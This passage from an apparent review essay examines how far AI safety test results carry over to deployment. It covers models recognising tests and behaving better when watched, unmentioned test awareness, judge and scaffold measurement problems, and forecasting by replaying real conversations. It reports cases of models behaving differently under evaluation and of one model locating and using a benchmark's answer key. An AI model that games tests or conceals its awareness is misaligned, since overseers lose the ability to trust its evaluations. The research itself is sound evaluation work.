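If the assistant recognises each test independently, the developer can compensate by running about 1.4 times as many tests. But confidence never rises above 77% if the tests share a cue that the assistant can recognise. Adding new topics doesn't help either, because the assistant can recognise a Spanish request for a poison recipe and an English request for a refund in the same way if both use the mock accounts. The developer would have to vary the accounts.

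Kaur describes the shared cue as a bottleneck. Suppose the model infers that it is under test and adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation. Its underlying safety, *S*, can then affect the results, *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, only through the choice of policy, *Z*. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, says that

I(*S*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) ≤ I(*S*; *Z*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another on average. A choice between two policies can reveal at most one bit about the model's safety, whether it governs ten tests or ten thousand. The developer therefore can't add up the evidence from a benchmark, an expert's attack and an automated search if the same choice governs all three. In the example, a safe assistant always behaves well in the tests, and an unsafe one has a 30% chance of recognising the cue and doing the same. The likelihood ratio of a clean run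 can therefore never fall below 0.3.

Kaur does not claim to have proved how tight this limit is in practice. The limit also applies only if one decision governs every conversation. If the model makes a separate decision in each conversation, the evidence can accumulate, as it does with independent recognition.

Recognition also weakens tests that performed well on a positive control, and the control won't show this if the reference model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. If half of the unsafe systems recognised that the expert who spent a week attacking the assistant was testing them, and behaved well, she would break 45% of unsafe systems instead of 90%. A week in which she failed to break the system would then cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 1.6 instead of 9.

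### The Evaluation Differential

In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, proposed measuring the change in behaviour directly, without first settling whether a model is "aware" of anything. Let *P*_T be the average of some property, such as the harm rate, when the model does a set of tasks in test-like contexts. Let *P*_D be its average on the same tasks in contexts that resemble deployment. The *Evaluation Differential* is

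ED = *P*_T − *P*_D.

To compare different properties, they divide it by the typical spread of the scores:

nED = ED/(σ_pool + ε), where σ_pool = √[(σ_T² + σ_D²)/2].

Here σ_T² and σ_D² are the variances of the scores in the two kinds of context, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by a number near zero. The same scoring rule has to apply in both contexts, because otherwise a difference in scoring could be mistaken for a difference in the model's behaviour.

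In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of cases in deployment. If other evidence puts the ED at −20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25% and the claim is false. With pass-or-fail scores, the nED is about −0.58, a medium effect by the usual conventions.

The effect size can mislead when harms are rare. If the shop's assistant does harm in 0.05% of tests and 1% of real conversations, the nED is about −0.13, which would normally count as negligible, even though the harm is twenty times as common in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend reporting both the effect size and the plain difference, and treat the plain difference as the main figure.

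They also prove that the differential can't be calculated from a pooled score. Suppose half the contexts are test-like and half resemble deployment. One model does harm in every test-like context and in none of the others, while a second model does harm half the time in both kinds. Both have a pooled harm rate of 50%, but the first has an ED of 1 and the second has an ED of 0. More runs won't distinguish the two models unless the developer scores each kind of context separately.

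Which claims survive depends on what they assert. The examples below apply the paper's categories to the shop.

| Claim | What Vishwarupe and colleagues would do |
|---|---|
| "A tester got the assistant to approve a fraudulent refund, so it can happen." | Keep it for the conditions tested |
| "Harm is no more common in use than in the tests." | Keep it if there is evidence that the test conditions make harm more likely |
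| "The assistant does harm in 0.05% of conversations." | Weaken it if behaviour differs between tests and use |
| "The assistant does harm in fewer than 0.1% of conversations." | Withdraw it for deployment if the ED implies a higher rate there |
| Any claim for which nobody can estimate the ED | Treat it as weakened until there is more evidence |

A failure in a test is therefore still good evidence that the model can fail in that way, but any sign that the model behaves better when tested weakens a clean result as evidence of safety.

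Vishwarupe and colleagues apply these categories to published incidents. In one, Anthropic used a method called Natural Language Autoencoders to look for internal signs that a model recognised a test. It found them on about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Nobody measured whether the model behaved differently in matched conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore treat the programming score as undetermined for deployment, and would suspend any claim that destructive actions are rare in use until someone makes that comparison.

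Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. Its score on the affected questions probably overstates its ability to answer ordinary research questions, which have no answer key.

Constructing contexts that resemble deployment is the hard part, and it brings back the extrapolator's circle. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend trying several versions of these contexts and letting outsiders challenge them, because a developer who alone decides what counts as deployment can choose a version that makes the differential small.

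### Experiments that change the model's belief

Some researchers have kept the task the same but changed the model's apparent belief about whether it was being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to avoid covert actions, then intervened on their reasoning. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, suppressing thoughts about being in a test increased covert actions, and introducing such thoughts reduced them. The training had also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement probably depended on that awareness. The experiment doesn't establish the rate of covert actions in deployment, because even with that awareness suppressed, a test differs from real use in other ways.

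Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a similar result. Hobbhahn says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

Such experiments can overstate the role of awareness, because the same internal activity may also contribute directly to refusals. Feng and colleagues looked for neurons in open models whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning. Initially, 12.6% to 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their average level outside those sentences cut that share to at most 1.4%. In the model QwQ-32B,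 refusals also fell, but losing the mentions of a test explained only 4% to 10% of the fall. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. When Feng and colleagues preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned, while mentions of a test stayed rare. A similar effect may partly explain the Sonnet result, so that result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

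A model's behaviour can also vary with what it thinks a test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they often made the model suspect a test. It refused in 34.7% of runs where it mentioned no test, 42.6% where it mentioned only a capability test, and 79.8% where it mentioned only a safety test. These figures are correlations, and the prompts that make a model suspect a test may also be the ones it would refuse anyway. Giving each prompt equal weight narrows the gap between the no-test and safety-test runs from 45 percentage points to 35.

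To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri took runs that mentioned no test, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a short statement about what the user was testing, and sampled 50 continuations for each of 52 prompts. The model complied 21.9 percentage points more often when the statement said the user was testing its ability to follow complex instructions than when it said the user was testing its ability to refuse. This shows that a developer who reports only how often a model suspects a test is combining beliefs with quite different effects. Both statements describe a test, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would respond if it believed the request was real.

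### Recognition that the model doesn't mention

Developers usually estimate evaluation awareness by having another model search the system's reasoning for remarks about tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum review, reports such remarks in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. However, a low rate may mean only that the model no longer mentions the tests it recognises.

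*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who tracked only these unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was declining. Asking afterwards is imperfect too, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have during the task.

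Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six open models. Internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones reasonably well in every model, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark contained no sign of awareness. The models were not reliably more likely to mention a test when their internal activity looked more test-like. However, internal measures may pick up the format of a prompt rather than its purpose.

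A model can also keep behaving differently in tests after its remarks about being tested disappear. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints (a kind of annotation) to Python code more often in test-like contexts. They resampled parts of one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained, and it still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models, because these models were trained to behave differently in tests.

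Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a particular symbol in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared on 91% of questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, but on none of the harmful requests from HarmBench. When the researchers told the model in its instructions that the conversation was an evaluation, the symbol appeared on 94% of the HarmBench requests. Without such a hint, the model may recognise a school-style quiz far more easily than a harmful request. The symbol is an imperfect guide to recognition, since the original model suspected an evaluation in 14% of its HarmBench responses. The researchers also tried three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

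For these reasons, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, compares how often the model mentions tests in safety evaluations and in real traffic, but warns that a lack of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests, where attackers try to get around a model's safeguards. Frequent remarks can be reason enough to distrust a result. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on the alignment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned tests so often.

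### When recognition matters less

A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently because of it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which the best frontier models scored up to 0.83 at telling tests from real use, and 0.95 when the transcripts showed a model working as an agent. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. These scores measure how well models classify transcripts when asked to. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about tests had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

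Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, also found that detection and behaviour were only weakly related. Only 1 of the 15 correlations among their measures of detection, behaviour and internal control was statistically significant. Some models that seemed good at detecting tests were mostly detecting the tests' format. The best open model scored 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, but no model scored above 0.622 once the researchers separated a prompt's format from its purpose. Sensitivity to format is still a problem for the shop if its tests have a format that customers never use.

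Models may also be more cautious when they believe a situation is real. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests under several framings. Average compliance was 18.0% with the original wording, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. These results suggest that tests make models look safer if the baseline is the original wording, but slightly less safe if the baseline is the "real" framing. Almost none of these effects appeared when a simple keyword judge scored the responses.

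The direction of the effect can differ between models. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a forum post based on 32,170 responses, telling Claude Opus 4.7 that safety researchers were about to review its response made it about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests. The same message made qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the prompts used for this comparison. If these results hold up, a test with obvious signs of an evaluation would make the first model look more dangerous than it is and the second look safer than it is. The shop would have to measure the effect for the model it uses, and again after replacing that model.

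Some suspicion also carries over into deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that a model may suspect a test because the task itself is unusual, such as a high-stakes job that nobody would yet give to an AI system. The same task would probably arouse the same suspicion in deployment, so the test could still be representative. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* provides some support, finding that awareness in its scenarios depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the setting looked. A customer who asks the shop's assistant for a nerve agent may therefore seem like a tester even when the request is genuine. But this reasoning covers only cues that also occur in real use. If the assistant is suspicious because it recognises the mock accounts, that suspicion will disappear when it sees real ones.

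## Whether a measurement procedure keeps its meaning in a new context

A model that recognises a test may behave differently with customers. But a score can also change when the behaviour stays the same. Scores come from a *measurement procedure*, which consists of the prompt, response format, scaffold, judge and scoring rule, and a procedure that measures behaviour accurately in one context can mismeasure it in another.

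Gringras found an example while comparing frameworks for building agents. The model's scores on the same factual questions differed by 48 points between two frameworks. With one framework, the model answered with a single letter. With the other, it wrote sentences such as "I can determine that...", and the scoring code read the word "I" as the letter of an answer option. Correcting the code cut the gap to 15 points, and Gringras attributes the rest to formatting too.

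If the shop's assistant discloses more addresses when its tools are on, the developer has to fix the assistant, but if the judge misreads the tool logs, the judge needs fixing. To find out which it is, the developer can keep the responses from both contexts and have one careful reader score both sets. A difference then points to the assistant's behaviour. The developer can also have two judges score the same set, in which case any difference must come from the scoring. Gringras made this second kind of comparison on stored responses. A keyword rule found leaked information in the intermediate steps of 160 out of 407 cases, but a language-model judge found it in only 18. Keyword rules can mistake an agent's long reasoning about a request for partial compliance, and they are less likely to make this mistake with a one-line refusal.

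### Measurement invariance

Psychologists meet the same problem when they give one questionnaire to people in two countries. If people in one country score higher for anxiety, they may be more anxious, or the translation may have made the questions easier to agree with. A procedure has *measurement invariance* if people with the same level of a trait have the same chance of each score in either group:

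P(score | trait, context) = P(score | trait).

The shop needs something similar to hold for its judge. Suppose the judge flags a share *s* of harmful responses and, by mistake, a share *f* of harmless ones. If the true harm rate is *h*, the judge will on average record a rate of

*f* + (*s* − *f*)*h*.

This is a straight line, with *f* as its zero point and *s* − *f* as its scale. Psychometricians often describe a test item with a similar line, and they distinguish three levels of invariance:

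- **Same structure.** The score depends on the same trait in both contexts. This fails if the shop asks for a customer's address with the tools on and then with them off. With the tools on, a pass shows that the assistant protects the address. With the tools off, it shows only that the assistant has no address to give.
- **Same scale.** A given difference in the trait produces the same difference in scores. This fails if the judge catches 90% of harmful replies in chat but only 50% of harmful actions in tool logs.
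- **Same zero point.** A system with no harm at all would get the same score in both contexts. This fails if the judge flags 1% of harmless replies in English and 3% in Spanish.

The table applies the formula to two systems whose true harm rates are 2% and 6% in every context.

| Context | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Recorded rate, 2% system | Recorded rate, 6% system |
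|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 90% | 1% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| English with tools | 50% | 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Spanish chat | 92% | 3% | 4.8% | 8.3% |

The gap between the systems is the same in Spanish as in English chat, so a comparison within either language is sound. With tools, the gap shrinks by almost half. A developer who compared figures from different rows could conclude that the worse system (3.9% with tools) was safer than the better one (4.8% in Spanish).

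The shop has promised an absolute rate, so it needs all three levels. Its target is 0.1%. If the judge's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.2% in a new context, that increase of 0.2 percentage points would be twice the harm rate the shop allows.

With results from many systems, a psychometrician can fit the scoring model twice, once with the same slopes and intercepts in both contexts and once letting them differ. If the first version fits clearly worse, the procedure is not invariant. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives two reasons not to assume invariance for language models. The first is that Jung and colleagues gave models questionnaires designed for people and found that the scores were related much as theory predicts, with models that scored higher for sexism tending to score higher for racism. But the questionnaires did not rank the models in the same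 order as their behaviour in matched tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. The second is that a test's structure can change from one generation of models to the next. In a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that a single factor explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived.

### Six models in four set-ups

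*Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras's main study, examined whether safety scores survive when a developer puts a model inside a scaffold. It used the February 2026 versions of six models: DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They answered four sets of questions:

- 800 items from BBQ, on social bias
- 817 from TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions
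- 500 requests from XSTest and OR-Bench, some harmful and some that only look harmful
- 500 opinion questions that test *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the second, a critic (the same model with different instructions) checks the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the model may revise it once. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each in a separate call, then combines the results. Gringras published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and analysed 60,112 scored responses.

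| Set-up | Safe responses across the four benchmarks | Change from direct calls (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

The effects of ReAct and the critic fell within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating two set-ups as equivalent. Map-reduce produced about one additional unsafe response for every 14 questions.

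The critic had a small average effect but caused large changes in both directions. It raised the TruthfulQA score from 83.5% to 87.6%, but cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passages contain the answer. A follow-up experiment, in which Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and changed only the instructions, suggests why. Strong instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, and the models more often answered "unknown" when the passage did give the answer. Strong instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. A scaffold's effect therefore depends on the wording of its instructions as well as its design. If the shop adds a critic that looks for privacy violations, it should also check whether the assistant now refuses to tell customers about their own orders.

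### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When the model split such a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of the options in 75 of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 calls that answered the parts. The final call received the whole question, including the options, but it had to work from answers the model had written without them.

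Gringras tested how much this mattered by putting the options back into every call and rerunning 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. Opus gave 189 safe answers with direct calls, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce when the options were restored. DeepSeek gave 162, 101 and 141. Four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost. Llama 4 recovered nothing, giving 158 safe answers with direct calls and 143 with each version of map-reduce. The missing options therefore explain only part of the loss. Even the recovery may not be due entirely to restoring the options, because the new prompt also told the model to consider them.

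Longer reasoning does not explain the loss. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same 200 items. The way the scaffold splits the task seems to matter more. In a small test on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered the score by 28 points, while one from the LangChain framework, which gave every call the original question, lowered it by 4.

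This case does not clearly belong to either of the two failures. The models did give worse answers, but partly because they were answering a different question in most of the calls. Gringras argues that the loss is real for anyone who runs these benchmarks through map-reduce, but is not simply a fall in the models' underlying safety. The shop's customers never supply answer options, so the part of the loss that depends on those options would not occur in use. But splitting customers' messages could remove other information. If a customer asks where a parcel is and mentions that it belongs to her neighbour, the model might disclose the neighbour's address in a call that contains only the first half of the message.

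### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions

Gringras tested the response format separately because the options had been lost. Five of the models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. They answered each version directly and through a scaffold that passed the whole question to every call, giving 4,400 responses in addition to the 60,112. Using the scaffold made little difference to the overall scores. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers.

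| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Scores differed between the two formats by about 5 to 20 points, except on the facts about AI, where the difference was not significant. The experiment cannot show how much of this difference came from the models' answers, because the scoring method changed along with the format. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers and compared it with a key, while a language model judged the open-ended answers. Models may be less sycophantic when the flattering answer is not listed as an option, or the judge may be more lenient than the key. Statisticians call two causes *confounded* when they always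 change together like this.

Gringras ran several checks for leniency. A language model reviewed 30 open-ended BBQ responses and found no overly generous verdicts. The same judge model scored answers to questions about AI facts, where open-ended answers scored no higher. But that test had only ten items, and its interval runs from −16 to +15 points. The judge also had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been accurate on facts and lenient on sycophancy. People who don't know which model wrote each answer could rescore the open-ended responses, which Gringras agrees would be a stronger check. A developer could also have the same judge read full-sentence answers to both versions, so that only the format varies.

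A developer could correct some format gaps more easily than others. On MMLU, every model scored 7.0 to 11.0 points higher in the multiple-choice version, so subtracting about 9 points from those scores would give a rough conversion. On sycophancy, the gap ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Opus. GPT-5.2 had the best multiple-choice score, at 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus, but Opus had the best open-ended score, at 75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2. Because the order of the models changed, no single correction can convert one set of scores into the other.

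### Opposite changes behind a stable average

In the main study, map-reduce raised the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but on the same questions Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Llama 4 started so low that even random answers would have improved its score. Randomness cannot explain the drop in Opus's score, because Opus ended up agreeing with users more often than it would by chance.

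Gringras looked for an explanation in the parts that the models split each question into. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in those parts in 50.4% of items, and Llama 4 did so in 25.8%. Opus resisted agreeing with the user 18.7% of the time when it repeated them and 46.0% of the time when it didn't repeat them. This analysis was exploratory, and a model may repeat the user's opinions on the same questions where it would agree anyway.

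Individual answers can change more than the averages suggest. On the facts about AI, map-reduce changed the result for 30.9% of items but moved the average by only 0.8 points. Reynolds cites a similar result from Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the average score typically moved by less than 1 percentage point, while the score on each question typically moved by nearly 7. An unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that a procedure still measures the same thing.

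Gringras also used generalizability theory to estimate how reliably one combined score would separate the models if someone chose different benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be anything from useless to very good. The analysis included only five models because Gemini had no valid sycophancy data. Small choices also changed the result. Leaving out the sycophancy test raised the estimate to 0.58, and using the data from before Gringras excluded faulty records lowered it to 0. The reliability of this score is too uncertain for anyone to base a release decision on it, though the study hasn't shown that a combined safety score is worthless.

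The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But on TruthfulQA, DeepSeek scored 47.5 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. A developer can therefore learn little from a scaffold's average effect about how it will affect one model on one kind of question.

Another team could address two weaknesses in the study. Gringras wrote simple scaffolds for the experiment, whereas commercial systems add retrieval, memory and many more tools. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduces the effect of map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding doesn't depend on including Opus.

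### Disagreement between judges

Changing the judge can change the score even if the format and the scaffold stay fixed. In Messing's April 2026 analysis of the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences involving the judges made up 73% of the variance in the average safety score. Dropping any one of the three judges left that share between 68% and 83%, so the disagreement did not come from a single outlying judge.

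Messing also calculated how much a developer would gain by having more judges score fewer responses. For the same number of model calls, the best such plans cut the standard error by a projected 9%, a small gain compared with the 49% from using three judges and three wordings.

The kind of disagreement between judges matters as well as the amount. If one judge is stricter than the others about everything, its zero point differs, and Messing suggests recalibrating or removing it. If judges disagree about particular responses, they may be applying different definitions of harm, and someone should read those responses. Neither step shows which judge is right. Messing leaves that to comparisons with human labels or cases whose answer is already known. The study used responses to only 36 prompts, and MLCommons, which produces AILuminate, paid for Messing's work on it.

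AILuminate version 1.0 combined several judges, whereas versions from 1.2 onwards use a single evaluator that MLCommons trained. If a system's grade changes between versions, the system may have changed or the new evaluator may be stricter. Scoring the same stored responses with the old and new evaluators would show whether the new one is stricter.

Scaffolds can similarly make rankings less certain. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents, publishes uncertainty intervals that do not overlap for 4 of 16 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. These intervals include only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. When Messing also included variation between tasks and between six scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

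### Sound studies that do not form a chain

Developers usually rely on more than one score, and combining scores can lead to a wrong conclusion even if the study behind each one is sound. The shop's supplier might report that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and the shop might find that its staff catch 95% of wrongful refunds before paying them. Multiplying the failure rates (1% × 5%) gives 1 in 2,000, which appears to meet the shop's target. But the staff check only refunds, so they would catch none of the addresses disclosed in e-mails.

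Reynolds calls this the non-composition principle. If C₁ and C₂ are two inferences and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference that runs through both, then

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

which means that good evidence for each step does not guarantee good evidence for the whole chain. Before joining two studies, Reynolds would compare five things at the point where they are supposed to meet: the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A difference in any of them needs its own evidence.

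Reynolds's main example is legal research. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. A law firm uses the model in a product that searches a database and drafts memos, and its lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations. These results don't show that the finished memos are reliable, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers weren't looking for missing cases. If the search misses a decisive case in 20% of requests, a fifth of the memos are defective, even though both results are still true.

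Something similar has happened in practice with legal research tools, which companies advertised as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. Reynolds reports that Magesh and colleagues later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and incomplete answers in more than 60% of queries to Thomson Reuters.

Two studies can also match in all five respects and still give a wrong prediction. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* the state of a draft and *Z* the state of the memo after review. The firm needs

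P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D*, *B*) P(*D* | *B*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. A study of reviewers usually gives only P(*Z* | *D*), the average over all systems. Using that average is safe if the benchmark score reveals nothing more about the final memo once the state of the draft is known. Reynolds describes how this can fail. Systems with high scores might mostly leave out cases, which reviewers overlook, while systems with low scores mostly invent citations, which reviewers notice. With invented numbers, suppose reviewers catch 6 of 10 defects from one system and 39 of 40 from the other, which is 90% overall:

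| System | Defective drafts per 100 | Defects predicted after review | Actual defects after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Low benchmark score | 40 | 4 | 1 |

The predicted order of the systems is wrong, even though both studies measured the same drafts correctly. Splitting "defect" into omissions and inventions would correct the prediction, but only if the reviewers recorded the two separately.

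One objection is that this adds nothing to existing theory, since Kane's framework already requires evidence for every assumption in an argument. Reynolds largely agrees, and describes the work as a procedure for applying that framework when different organisations produce the separate studies. Kane's observation that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link applies only if the links are joined. With AI products, the supplier tests the model and the customer tests the product, but often nobody checks whether the supplier's results apply to the product.

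The firm can avoid the chain by testing the finished memos directly. Reynolds describes a test with 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods, for which lawyers have listed the decisive cases in advance. The firm will accept a use only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of defective memos is below 3% and every citation in the memos leads to a source. The results below are invented to show how the verdicts can differ.

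| Use | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clauses, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved (upper bound 3.11%) |
| Notice periods | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| A later version of the product | Not tested | Not tested | Unresolved |

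This study supports one use of the product but does not show that the benchmark predicted anything. Because the firm tested only one product, it cannot know whether products with higher benchmark scores write better memos. In Reynolds's terms, the local test *replaces* the benchmark. The shop could do the same by sampling complete conversations, including e-mails and refunds, after its staff have finished their checks.

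### Whether a score can leave its context

Taken strictly, these findings suggest that a score applies only to the procedure that produced it. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept part of this view, arguing that a benchmark score alone measures, at best, performance on a particular dataset and problem. Gringras likewise concludes that developers must test every configuration they use.

No developer can follow that rule strictly, because every change to a prompt, a tool or a customer database creates a new configuration, which would make earlier test results irrelevant. Freiesleben and Zezulka propose adding explicit assumptions. The developer states the conclusion, lists the assumptions needed to infer it from the score, gathers evidence for and against each one, and narrows the conclusion where the evidence is weak. Measurement invariance is one such assumption, and a developer can test it.

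*Calibration* goes further and converts a score into the quantity that matters. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. They warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. One of their proposals is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of requests involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, these topics made up about 5 and 14 in 10,000 queries. The calibrated rates are about 1 and 7 in 100,000, so the relative gap between the two topics is much wider after calibration.

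Like reweighting, this corrects for how often each kind of request occurs, but it assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark ones and that the scoring rule means the same thing in both places. The developer has to check these assumptions separately.

The second is the easier to check, with planted transcripts like those that can expose a blind judge. Suppose the shop plants 100 harmful tool logs. If the judge flags all 100, the rule of three puts its miss rate for logs like these below about 3%. If it flags only 50, the developer can estimate the true harm rate by solving the judge's formula for *h*:

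*h* = (recorded rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a recorded rate of 2% corresponds to an actual harm rate of about 2.0% with tools. In chat, where the judge catches 90% of harmful replies, it corresponds to about 1.1%.

Estimating the false-alarm rate takes more work when harm is rare, because showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless logs without a false alarm. The shop can avoid most of this work by having a person read every response that the judge flags. Planted logs also have to resemble real ones. A judge that detects an address in a tidy mock log may miss it in a long chain of forwarded messages, so the shop should create some planted logs by inserting a disclosure into real conversations. If the recorded rates still differ between contexts after this correction, the developer has good reason to look for the cause in the assistant's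 behaviour.

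## Forecasts of deployed behaviour checked against real use

Developers can check how well their tests predict real use by writing down a forecast before release and measuring the same behaviour afterwards. OpenAI has tried this with *deployment simulation*, which its researchers described in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations between users and an older model and had the new model write the next reply.

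### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the judge's instructions for each tracked behaviour. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
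5. After release, have the same judge score real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

Once the shop has an assistant in service, it could test a successor by replaying last month's conversations. These would already contain each language and topic in roughly the right proportions.

OpenAI's study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking acted as the judge and looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates, but worked out those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2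 in retrospect.

### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a way to predict this, using a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The set covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes to predict over three releases, and both methods were tested on the same 27.

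| Changes to predict | Replay was right | Difficult prompts were right |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 20 | 16 |
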